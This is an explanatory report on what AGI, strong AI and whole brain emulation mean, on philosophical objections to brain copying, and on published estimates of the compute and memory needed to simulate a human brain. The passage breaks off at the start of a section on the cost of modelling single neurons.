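# General AI, Whole Brain Emulation and the Compute They Would Need

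## What general AI, strong AI and whole brain emulation mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a machine that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a brain's workings on a computer. The two ideas are separate, but writers have linked them for decades because the brain is the one object everyone agrees has human-level intelligence, and a faithful copy ought to have it too. Many people reason that running such a copy would take an enormous amount of computation, so human-level machine intelligence must be far beyond present computers. Judging that inference requires clear definitions, since several of the main terms have more than one meaning.

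### General AI and its rival names

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was worried about self-replicating factories and automated armies. He used the term for machines that match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems might follow the brain's design but did not have to, and that they did not have to be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

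This definition is slightly odd because it begins by comparing the machine with the brain as hardware, but the rest is about work. Gubrud also used the hardware comparison to estimate when general AI might arrive. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolations, which had computers equalling and then overtaking brains, dollar for dollar, within a few decades. The inference from brain-sized hardware to human-level ability is therefore as old as the term itself, though people now use it to argue that general AI is far off, whereas Gubrud thought it showed that general AI might be fairly near.

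The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he emailed friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said the problem with the working title was that narrow AI is real AI too.

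"Narrow AI" is the usual opposite of general AI. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), defined it as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks. His examples included software that routes email, lands aeroplanes and diagnoses heart disease. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its task. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives examples including the company's own Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Neither can do much outside its own task. General AI differs from narrow AI in breadth, so superhuman skill at one task does not make a system general.

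The threshold for "general" is less clear. Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. *AGI*, a brief from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a stricter definition, AI that automates most non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. An estimate of the compute needed for "human-level AI" is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which definition it uses.

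"Strong AI" is a more confusing term because it began as the name of a philosophical thesis. The philosopher John Searle coined the distinction between strong and weak AI. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he describes weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle was arguing against claims that a program by Roger Schank at Yale understood the short stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentions eating.

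In the Forbes article *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, which is close to what Goertzel and Legg meant by AGI. Goertzel says he avoided the term "strong AI" because Searle had already given it another meaning, and because its opposite, "weak", seemed a needlessly insulting label for a program like Deep Blue, which plays chess well.

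A system could be general AI without being strong AI, or the reverse. Searle imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols to symbols. By following the rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Now suppose someone extends the rulebook until the room can draft contracts, prove theorems and plan a factory as well as human professionals do. The room would be general AI by Gubrud's standard, because it does the work, but it would not be strong AI by Searle's, because nothing in the room understands the work. Conversely, if Schank's program had really understood its restaurant stories, it would have been strong AI in Searle's sense but too narrow to be general AI.

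Searle holds that no program is sufficient for understanding, whatever machine it runs on. His objection does not depend on the machine's speed, so the claim that strong AI is impossible in his sense has no bearing on whether today's computers are big enough for general AI. This is true whether or not his Chinese room argument is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records that many philosophers reject it.

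"True AI" has no fixed meaning. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Room Argument* (2004) uses "true artificial intelligence" to mean a program with a mind, the idea Searle argues against. METR cites a 2025 headline in which "true AGI" means ten per cent economic growth, a threshold that it attributes to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's site, treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as one thing and defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant domain. By that definition, a machine exactly as capable as a person would not count. A prediction that "true AI" is decades away could therefore refer to any of these.

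### Emulation and simulation

People mix up two terms for brain copying, simulation and emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It defines a simulation as something that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal route. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

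Their illustration is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary is a small amount of output from a very complicated organ, and many different brains could have written the same pages, so the text doesn't contain enough information to determine which brain wrote it.

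The example is about copying a particular person, and this failure defeats that purpose. It matters much less for general AI, because a machine can be an excellent lawyer without anyone's childhood memories. In this respect, emulation requires more than general AI does.

Most of the later disagreement about how much compute an emulation needs comes from the phrase "at some chosen level of biophysical detail". A modeller can treat each neuron as a single unit with no shape, divide it into connected segments with their own voltages, or simulate individual molecules. Each choice gives a different emulation of the same brain and requires a different amount of computation. Nobody knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues treat that as an empirical question and list many things beyond neurons that could matter, such as hormones, the brain's non-neuronal glial cells and the diffusion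 of signalling molecules. They place brain models on seven scales, including accuracy of wiring, variety of cell types, capacity to change with experience, and resolution in time, and they set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation. A model that meets this minimum can still be a bad copy, because faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match the living brain.

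"Whole" also needs a definition, since researchers use the word inconsistently. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to include at least 90 per cent of the target brain's neurons, or about 77 billion for a human. The cerebellum holds roughly four fifths of all human neurons, so a model of the cerebral cortex alone would not qualify, however detailed it was.

Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. Engineers commonly call any large network of model neurons a "brain simulation", even if its wiring is random and it produces no recognisable behaviour. In news reports, "human-scale" usually describes the number of units in the simulated network, not its ability to think.

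### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites, and these signals push the voltage across its outer membrane up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that slightly changes the next cell's voltage. Synapses differ in strength and change with use, and neuroscientists think much of learning and memory consists of such changes.

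The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. This tenfold uncertainty carries over to any compute estimate that multiplies by the synapse count. The number of neurons alone does not track intelligence very well. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 257 billion neurons for the elephant, three times the human figure.

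The brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. People often compare that with the power consumption of a data centre. The comparison is fair for energy, and it shows that a physical object can do the brain's work on very little power. It doesn't show how many arithmetic operations a computer would need for the same work, since the brain does not work by doing arithmetic on stored numbers. The brain's parts are also slow. Gubrud noted in 1997 that the active elements of computers already passed signals a million times faster than neurons do. The brain compensates by having an enormous number of parts active at once.

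### Units of compute

The standard unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine performs them. Writers often use "FLOPS" for both, which has caused much confusion. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

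AI developers use both quantities because a model is first trained and then run. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers using many examples, and developers measure the total computation in FLOP. Running the finished model takes computation for as long as it is in use, so the natural measure is FLOP/s. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy the same 10^15 FLOP/s machine for more than 300 years, or ten thousand such machines for about twelve days, but one machine might then be enough to run the finished model. An estimate of the brain's moment-to-moment activity should be compared with the compute needed to run a model, not with a training total.

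The numbers are large enough that people compare them by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. The prefixes go up in steps of a thousand: tera is 10^12, peta 10^15 and exa 10^18. Kurzweil's article offers some practice. He thought that 10 quadrillion calculations a second, or 10^16, would provide a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions, and he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 100 trillion, or 10^14. The gap was two orders of magnitude. (His "calculations" are not strictly FLOP, though people usually read them that way.)

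Speeds in FLOP/s also depend on the precision of the numbers used. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, which gives about sixteen significant decimal digits, or in 16 bits, which gives two or three. Traditional scientific computing uses 64-bit numbers, and so does the test behind the best-known ranking of supercomputers. Neural networks work with less precise numbers, so makers of AI chips advertise speeds at 16 bits or fewer. The same chip can be ten or more times faster at 16 bits than at 64, so two published figures may differ by an order of magnitude without either machine being better.

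FLOP/s also doesn't measure memory. A computer with a tenth of the necessary speed can still run a brain model ten times slower than real time, but one without enough memory to hold the model's state can hardly run it at all. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neuron models would take around 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 AI chip, is fast enough for that, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to seven of them.

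### The claim and the questions inside it

This report examines the claim that human-level machine intelligence is far beyond present computers because a working copy of a human brain is. The claim combines three questions that can have quite different answers, though it sounds like a single statement about hardware.

The computation needed to simulate the brain's parts depends on the level of detail, and it rises steeply as the model moves from whole neurons towards molecules.

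Another question is how much compute it takes to match the brain's performance by any method. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second answers this question, because it assumes a functional equivalent of each brain region rather than a simulation of its cells. There is no obvious reason why the method that needs the least compute should imitate the brain's chemistry. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic without imitating how a clerk does it.

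Compute may not be what is missing. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough of it by around 2020, and wrote in 2005 that the controversy had already moved to the algorithms. For emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between chips now limit mammal-scale simulations more than raw processing does, and that the lack of data about real brains is a more fundamental limit than any of these. A molecule-by-molecule copy of a brain could therefore stay out of reach for a very long time while a machine of quite different design did the same work on existing chips. Existing chips might also be powerful enough without anyone knowing what program to run on them.

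## The argument that copying a brain would produce general AI

Brain emulation attracts people partly because it seems to get round the problem of not knowing what program to run. If engineers could copy the workings of something already intelligent, nobody would have to design an intelligent program from scratch. The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. They have it because of their physical workings, meaning their cells, the connections between the cells and the signals that pass along them.
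3. A computer can calculate those workings, moment by moment.
4. So a faithful enough copy, running on a computer, would have general intelligence too, even if nobody had a theory of what intelligence is.

The four steps above give no date, so someone could accept them all and still expect nobody to copy a brain for a thousand years. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version that adds a forecast in *The Singularity* (2010). The Alignment Forum page *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* quotes his premises, which are that the human brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, and that if we emulate it there will be AI. He concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long. Defeaters are events, such as a nuclear war, that would stop the work, and by "before long" Chalmers means within centuries.

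The claim that no theory of intelligence is necessary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap behind the definition of emulation given earlier. They think that building an emulation requires a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why a patch of cortex has the layout it has. Suppose that rhythmic firing across the brain binds colour and shape into one perceived object. A correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if the modellers had never heard of it. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that modellers would still have to decide which data matter and know enough about normal brain activity to notice when the copy is going wrong.

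### The assumptions behind it

Sandberg and Bostrom follow the writer Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs an untested technology should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. Their list is longer than one would expect from the four steps. In the table, a "Turing machine" is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

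| Assumption | What it asserts | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Everything, minds included, depends on the physical | Philosophical argument |
| Multiple realisability | Different physical materials can have the same mental state | Mostly philosophical argument, though a convincing emulation would be evidence |
| Computability | A Turing machine can compute brain activity, or the parts it cannot compute make no difference to behaviour | Look for a human ability that no program could have |
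| Non-organicism | Knowing the parts and their interactions is enough, without understanding the whole | Build emulations of small nervous systems |
| Scale separation | Below some level, finer detail makes no functional difference | Compare models at several levels with the living tissue |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them | Laboratory work on cells and synapses |
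| Simulation tractability | A computer that people could really build can run the model | Engineering |
| Brain-centredness | The brain and some parts of the body are enough | Connect emulations to simulated bodies |

The philosophical assumptions matter less than one might expect. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism "convenient but not necessary", because on some non-physicalist theories a mind would appear in an emulation as well. Multiple realisability matters only to someone who wants the copy to have mental states. They think an emulation could go as far as doing a human job without any strong metaphysical assumption. (A soul that pushed neurons about would cause trouble, but it would also make neurons fire without a physical cause, and a laboratory could look for that.)

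Scale separation matters most, because emulation is only practical if the brain's large-scale behavior can be predicted without simulating all the smaller-scale detail. Computers have this property. A program can imitate an old computer perfectly by copying what happens to its stored bits, while ignoring the electric currents that its logic operations depend on. Physicists can likewise predict how a laser beam builds up without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like this. They mention one awkward finding, that electrically stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is a good reason not to average neurons into groups, but it isn't evidence that single molecules matter.

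The argument also needs a standard for what counts as "faithful enough". Sandberg and Bostrom rank criteria for success, starting with a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. The next level is a model that shows brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. It is followed by a "species generic" emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, and then an emulation of one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. The three highest criteria, which they list but mostly set aside, are filling a human social role such as a job, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. General AI, as most people define it, requires only the species-generic level or the ability to do human jobs.

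### Searle and the water pipes

In Searle's Chinese room, a man follows rules for Chinese symbols without understanding them. Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a version that involves copying a brain, in which a program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker reads a story and answers questions. They argued that if such a machine doesn't understand Chinese, we would have to deny that the speaker does.

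Searle answered with a thought experiment in which the man in the room works a huge system of water pipes and valves, with each connection corresponding to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Some might object that the man and the pipes understand it together, and Searle replies that the man could memorise the whole system and do the firings in his imagination. He says the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

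Searle's critics can fairly reply that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, so one component's failure to understand proves little about the whole system. The two sides disagree about whether understanding comes from the pattern of activity or from something about living tissue, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the question.

General AI doesn't depend on whether a simulated brain understands anything, since Searle's pipes, like his original room, give the right replies either way. Searle also considers a robot with a simulated brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, and agrees that it would be "irresistible" to credit it with a mind until one learned how it worked. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* lists the idea that consciousness isn't fundamental to human intelligence among the most debated premises. Searle's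 thought experiment can't be used to argue that consciousness is fundamental and that a machine without it would fail at difficult work, because the experiment only works if perfect performance without understanding is possible.

### Penrose and physics that no computer can calculate

The physicist Roger Penrose raised an objection that, if correct, would also limit performance. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It shows that any consistent set of formal rules that is rich enough for arithmetic and that a machine could check leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. Yet a mathematician who knows that the rules are sound can see that the statement is true. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight goes beyond any such set of rules, and so beyond any program. He inferred that the brain must use some physical process that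 no computer can calculate, and he expected to find it in a future theory joining quantum mechanics to gravity.

The usual reply is that a mathematician's reasoning might follow a program too complicated for her ever to know that its rules are sound. In that case, she could not see that the statement the program cannot prove is true. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, which sound rules would never produce. A copy that matched them, mistakes included, would be enough for general AI.

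A physical process can be quantum and still computable, though people often confuse "quantum" with "non-computable". *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, a 2023 article on computing with physical materials, gives the standard view that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system whose defining equations are known. That includes ordinary quantum mechanics, although the simulation can take an absurd amount of computation. Sandberg and Bostrom consider microtubules, the protein filaments inside cells where the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum computation occurs. If each of the brain's roughly 10^16 microtubules held one quantum bit, no conventional computer could ever simulate the system, but a suitable quantum computer might. Quantum computation in the brain would therefore make emulation far harder, but only new, non-computable physics would make it impossible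 on any computer.

There is little evidence for either. Sandberg and Bostrom cite calculations that quantum superpositions in the relevant parts of a neuron would collapse within 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. Supporters of quantum theories answer that something might shield the superpositions for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that if every cell contained such a powerful computer, it would be odd for evolution to have built a large brain as well, since neurons use so much energy. Their informal estimate was that an emulation is "very unlikely" to need quantum computation.

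If Penrose was right after all, a bigger supercomputer wouldn't help, because on his view the missing ability isn't a matter of speed. His objection is a reason to think that computers are the wrong kind of machine, not that present ones are too small.

### Chaos, noise and continuous signals

A brain's activity may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state grow until they change its later activity completely. Even three connected neurons can behave this way. If so, a copy with one voltage wrong in the tenth decimal place would soon behave differently from the original.

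Chaos in the brain would make emulation impossible under a strict definition. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t and I its inputs, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where the rule f turns each state into the next. A strict simulation must start close to x and stay within a fixed tolerance of it, and a strict emulation must also use the same rule f. No model of a chaotic system can stay close for long, however good its rule is. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore adopt a softer standard, under which the copy may differ from the original as long as it behaves within the range expected of the original under the same noise or chaos. In practice, the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random fluctuations.

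This seems the right standard, since a living brain couldn't meet the strict one either. If a person's morning were restarted with a few molecules moved, she might say different things at breakfast, but she would be no less intelligent. *From baconian to popperian neuroscience* (2012) replies briefly to the idea that the brain's complexity rules out accurate prediction. It points out that the planets are a complex dynamical system too, and that such systems can be very stable or very sensitive. The way to find out how far mathematics can describe the brain is to try.

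The mathematician Alan Turing answered a similar worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), that a digital computer might never be able to mimic the nervous system because it works in separate steps and the nervous system works with continuous quantities. Turing compared the brain with a differential analyser, a mechanical calculator that also works with continuous quantities and so makes small errors. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will print when asked for pi. But it can answer 3.14 about half the time and 3.13 or 3.15 most of the rest, and a questioner would then struggle to tell the two machines apart.

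A computer can also keep its rounding errors much smaller than the brain's own noise. If it stores a signal in M bits, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log10(2^M) decibels, or six decibels per bit. Sixteen bits give roughly 96 decibels, a ratio of about 65,000 to one. Sandberg and Bostrom note that voltages recorded in brain tissue vary by millivolts against a background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio nearer a hundred to one. Where the randomness is useful, as it is in some sensory cells that detect faint signals, the program can add random numbers.

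### Turing's Wager

The same 1950 paper is the source of an argument that nobody could work out what the brain computes. Turing was answering the claim that humans can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does. He replied that we can never be sure we have searched long enough to rule out laws that govern behaviour. As an example, he described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs, even in a thousand years, to predict the output for a number not yet tried. At two seconds each, trying every possible input would take more than 600 million years.

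Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, read this as a forecast about neuroscience. They credit Turing with the view that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years. The passage doesn't go that far. Turing used the program to show that a machine can follow laws that an observer will never discover, which supports the idea that people might be machines. The forecast doesn't depend on Turing having made it, though. Thwaites and colleagues note that the brain has tens of thousands of inputs, and that even for the Manchester program the possible calculations might outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. They argue that modelling the brain would take far too long, but don't claim that it is impossible.

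Scanning may avoid this problem, because the wager concerns someone who sees only questions and answers. An engineer who could read the Manchester machine's 1,000 units of storage could copy their contents into a second machine of the same design and get the same replies without learning the formula. Emulation proposes to do roughly the same with a brain. Thwaites and colleagues accept that measurements from inside the machine narrow the search, but they think the gain is small, partly because nobody knows how to write equations for abilities such as recognising faces or understanding language. An emulator needs equations for neurons and synapses instead, and if those are right, face recognition should follow.

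Medical cases give some reason to think that a scan of the brain's structure could be enough. People have recovered from near-drowning in icy water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still themselves. Whatever makes a brain intelligent apparently survives in its physical structure when the signals stop. A copy made from a scan would probably lose only its memory of the last moments before the scan.

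Copying a brain only partly avoids the guessing, though. The engineer in the example already knows how the Manchester machine's components work, but a researcher copying a brain would still have to work out how its cells behave. Electron microscopes show the shape and wiring of neurons but reveal little about the molecules that set the strength of a synapse or the excitability of a cell. As Zanichelli and colleagues report, nobody can yet infer function reliably from structure, and passive recordings of brain activity often fit many different settings of a model equally well. The problem is milder than the one Turing's challenger faced, because a researcher who wants the rule for one type of cell can stimulate it, block its channels one at a time and watch what happens.

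### Whether a brain needs a body

Some critics hold that intelligence belongs to a whole animal acting in the world, not to a brain on its own. Some evidence supports this view. Walking, for instance, depends on a continuous loop between nerve signals, muscles, the swing of the limbs and feedback from the senses. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Hormones, nutrients and other chemicals surrounding the brain also affect mood and attention.

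Sandberg and Bostrom respond that an emulation would also have a body, either a virtual one in a virtual world or a robot. They say early emulations would need only an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right kind of signals to function, rather than a convincing one that feels like the original. By 2004 an ordinary workstation could run a model of a moving human body with 200 bones. Simulating the spinal cord, which learns some movements by itself, would add about 13.5 million neurons, a tiny number compared with the brain's. An emulation with a generic spinal cord might need months to learn to walk, much like a patient after a spinal injury.

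The body probably matters less for general AI than for a faithful copy of a person. Turing thought that a machine could learn without legs or eyes, and gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and became highly educated. She and her teacher needed some way to communicate in both directions. Her case shows that a mind can do without some senses, but because she had a body and a sense of touch, it doesn't show whether a mind could do without all of them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that experts still disagree about whether an emulation must include the whole body, and that linking brain models to simulated bodies is not yet standard practice.

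### A sufficient route and not a necessary one

If all the assumptions hold, copying a brain is sufficient for general AI, but the four steps don't show that it is necessary. They imply that one particular program, the copy, would be generally intelligent, and they don't rule out others. Inferring that we cannot run general AI because we cannot run a copy of a brain requires the further assumption that no program that needs less compute would be generally intelligent. The emulation argument doesn't support that assumption. It gives a reason for optimism about general AI, since it implies that at least one suitable program exists. The compute needed to run the copy is therefore an upper bound on what general AI requires, not a lower bound.

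A program could probably do what the brain does with less compute than an emulation needs, because it needn't copy how the brain works, just as a calculator needn't imitate a clerk. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that even a computer imitating another computer can often skip steps, by doing a sum on its own processor when only the result matters. A designer could presumably also leave out any brain mechanisms that keep cells alive or compensate for slow neurons.

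AI researchers have mostly believed from the start that they could build AI without studying the brain. Searle was surprised that any of them would offer the brain simulator reply, because he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was to understand the mind without studying the brain. If AI required knowing how the brain worked, he wrote, "we wouldn't bother with AI". Turing suggested writing a fairly simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try changes to the design and keep the versions that learned better. Turing compared this process to evolution and hoped it would be faster.

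Partial success at brain copying could also produce general AI before anyone emulated a whole brain. To build an emulation, researchers have to discover which details of neurons matter and how synapses change with learning. An AI designer could use those discoveries without scanning anyone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of cortical circuits and learning rules that turn out to run efficiently as a general learning system. A laboratory could then apply those rules to a network of any size and train it on whatever data it chose. Sandberg and Bostrom add that if human-level AI came first, some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain would disappear, although a powerful AI might also speed up the neuroscience that emulation needs.

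## Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain's parts

Published estimates of the compute needed to run a copy of a brain, and so of the upper bound on what general AI requires, differ enormously. Zanichelli and colleagues give the range in the 2008 roadmap as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, and the roadmap's most detailed model would need far more than 10^30 FLOP/s. Almost all such estimates come from the same short multiplication and differ because researchers chose different inputs.

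### Parts, updates and operations

The multiplication is:

FLOP/s = number of parts × updates per second × FLOP per update

A part is anything whose state the program tracks, such as a synapse or a short stretch of dendrite. An update is a recalculation of that state. The estimate is the speed a computer needs to run the model in real time, so that one second of brain activity takes one second to simulate.

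Synapses are the natural thing to count, because they outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one. Suppose a human brain has 10^14 of them, the low end of the usual range, and a program recalculates every one each 0.1 milliseconds. That makes 10,000 updates a second. If an update takes a single operation, the total is:

10^14 × 10^4 × 1 = 10^18 FLOP/s

A realistic synapse takes more than one operation, and ten would raise the total to 10^19.

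The 0.1 millisecond step has a biological basis. Sandberg and Bostrom note that ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, open in about that time. Spike timing also matters, because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds.

Most of this work is wasted, though. If neurons fire about once a second, a given synapse receives a spike in only one of every 10,000 steps, and in the other 9,999 the program recalculates something that is fading away in a predictable manner. An event-driven program instead keeps a queue of spikes that are due to arrive and jumps from one to the next. At one spike a second and one operation per spike, the total is:

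10^14 × 1 × 1 = 10^14 FLOP/s

The estimate has dropped by four orders of magnitude, although the brain, the number of synapses and the model of each synapse are unchanged.

Jumping ahead is only legitimate if the program can work out what happened in the meantime. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, allows this. It treats the membrane as a leaky store of charge, with a voltage u that obeys

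τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, u_rest the resting voltage and τ a constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When no current arrives, a voltage that starts at u_0 is u_rest + (u_0 − u_rest)e^(−t/τ) after time t. The program can evaluate that formula once, whether the gap lasted a tenth of a millisecond or half a second. More realistic neuron models have no such formula, so a program has to step through them.

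The saving also depends on how often neurons fire. It is roughly 1 divided by the product of the firing rate and the time step, so it falls from 10,000-fold at one spike a second to 1,000-fold at ten and 100-fold at a hundred. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in large, dense networks with many spikes, managing the queue can cancel much of the saving. They still expect event-driven methods to cut the compute for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude.

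Sandberg and Bostrom, however, call the two methods "about equally fast" because they had in mind a time-based program that updates every neuron at each step but updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. With 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses on each and one spike per neuron per second, this program performs 10^15 neuron updates and delivers 10^15 spikes every second. An event-driven program also handles about 10^15 spikes per second. The large increase in compute therefore comes from recalculating every synapse at every step, which a time-based program can also avoid.

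### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom did the multiplication for a series of models, each more detailed than the last. They adapted the series from one John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop in Oxford. They give no compute figure for the two coarsest models, which treat the brain as a set of modules or connected regions, or for the finest, which would simulate quantum interactions. The table shows their figures for the rest, for a human brain running in real time.

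| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Favoured at the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | Yes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each small segment of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | Yes |
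| 6. Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism | 10^25 | 10^6 | Yes |
| 7. Proteome | The above, plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 10^7 | |
| 8. States of protein complexes | The above, plus how proteins join together | 10^27 | 10^8 | |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | The above, plus where they are inside the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | |
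| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6, a range that covers seven orders of magnitude in compute. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum that could capture what is particular to one person's brain, but that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of synapses probably call for level 6 or finer. The poll reflects the opinions of a small group of invited experts in 2007.

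Memory grows much more slowly than compute at first. From level 4 to level 5, memory increases by only a quarter, while compute increases by a factor of ten thousand. The finer model stores only slightly more values than the coarser one, but it has to recalculate them more often and with longer equations.

The figures are rough, and some don't follow from the factors printed beside them. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second. These multiply to 10^19 FLOP a second, but they give 10^18. For level 5, they list 10^15 segments at 1,000 FLOP per millisecond each, which comes to 10^21 FLOP a second. Their figure of 10^22 requires 1,000 FLOP at every 0.1 millisecond step instead. They call the estimates "quite debatable". They used them to forecast dates, and on their hardware trends a tenfold error moved a date by only about five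 years. On the faster trend, $1 million would buy enough processing for level 4 in 2019, level 5 in 2033 and level 6 in 2044. On the slower trend, the dates were 2042, 2068 and 2087.

Estimates also vary within a single level. Among the older spiking-level estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, Kurzweil's from 1999 was 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. Another ranged from 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations a second, because its author allowed for 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 spikes a second. Those firing rates are at least a hundred times the one in the worked example.

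### What it costs to model one neuron

The compute needed for an update depends on the model of the neuron. Researchers have a good idea of how much each model needs, because they have been running such models since Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published theirs in 1952. Working out a single spike with a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours.

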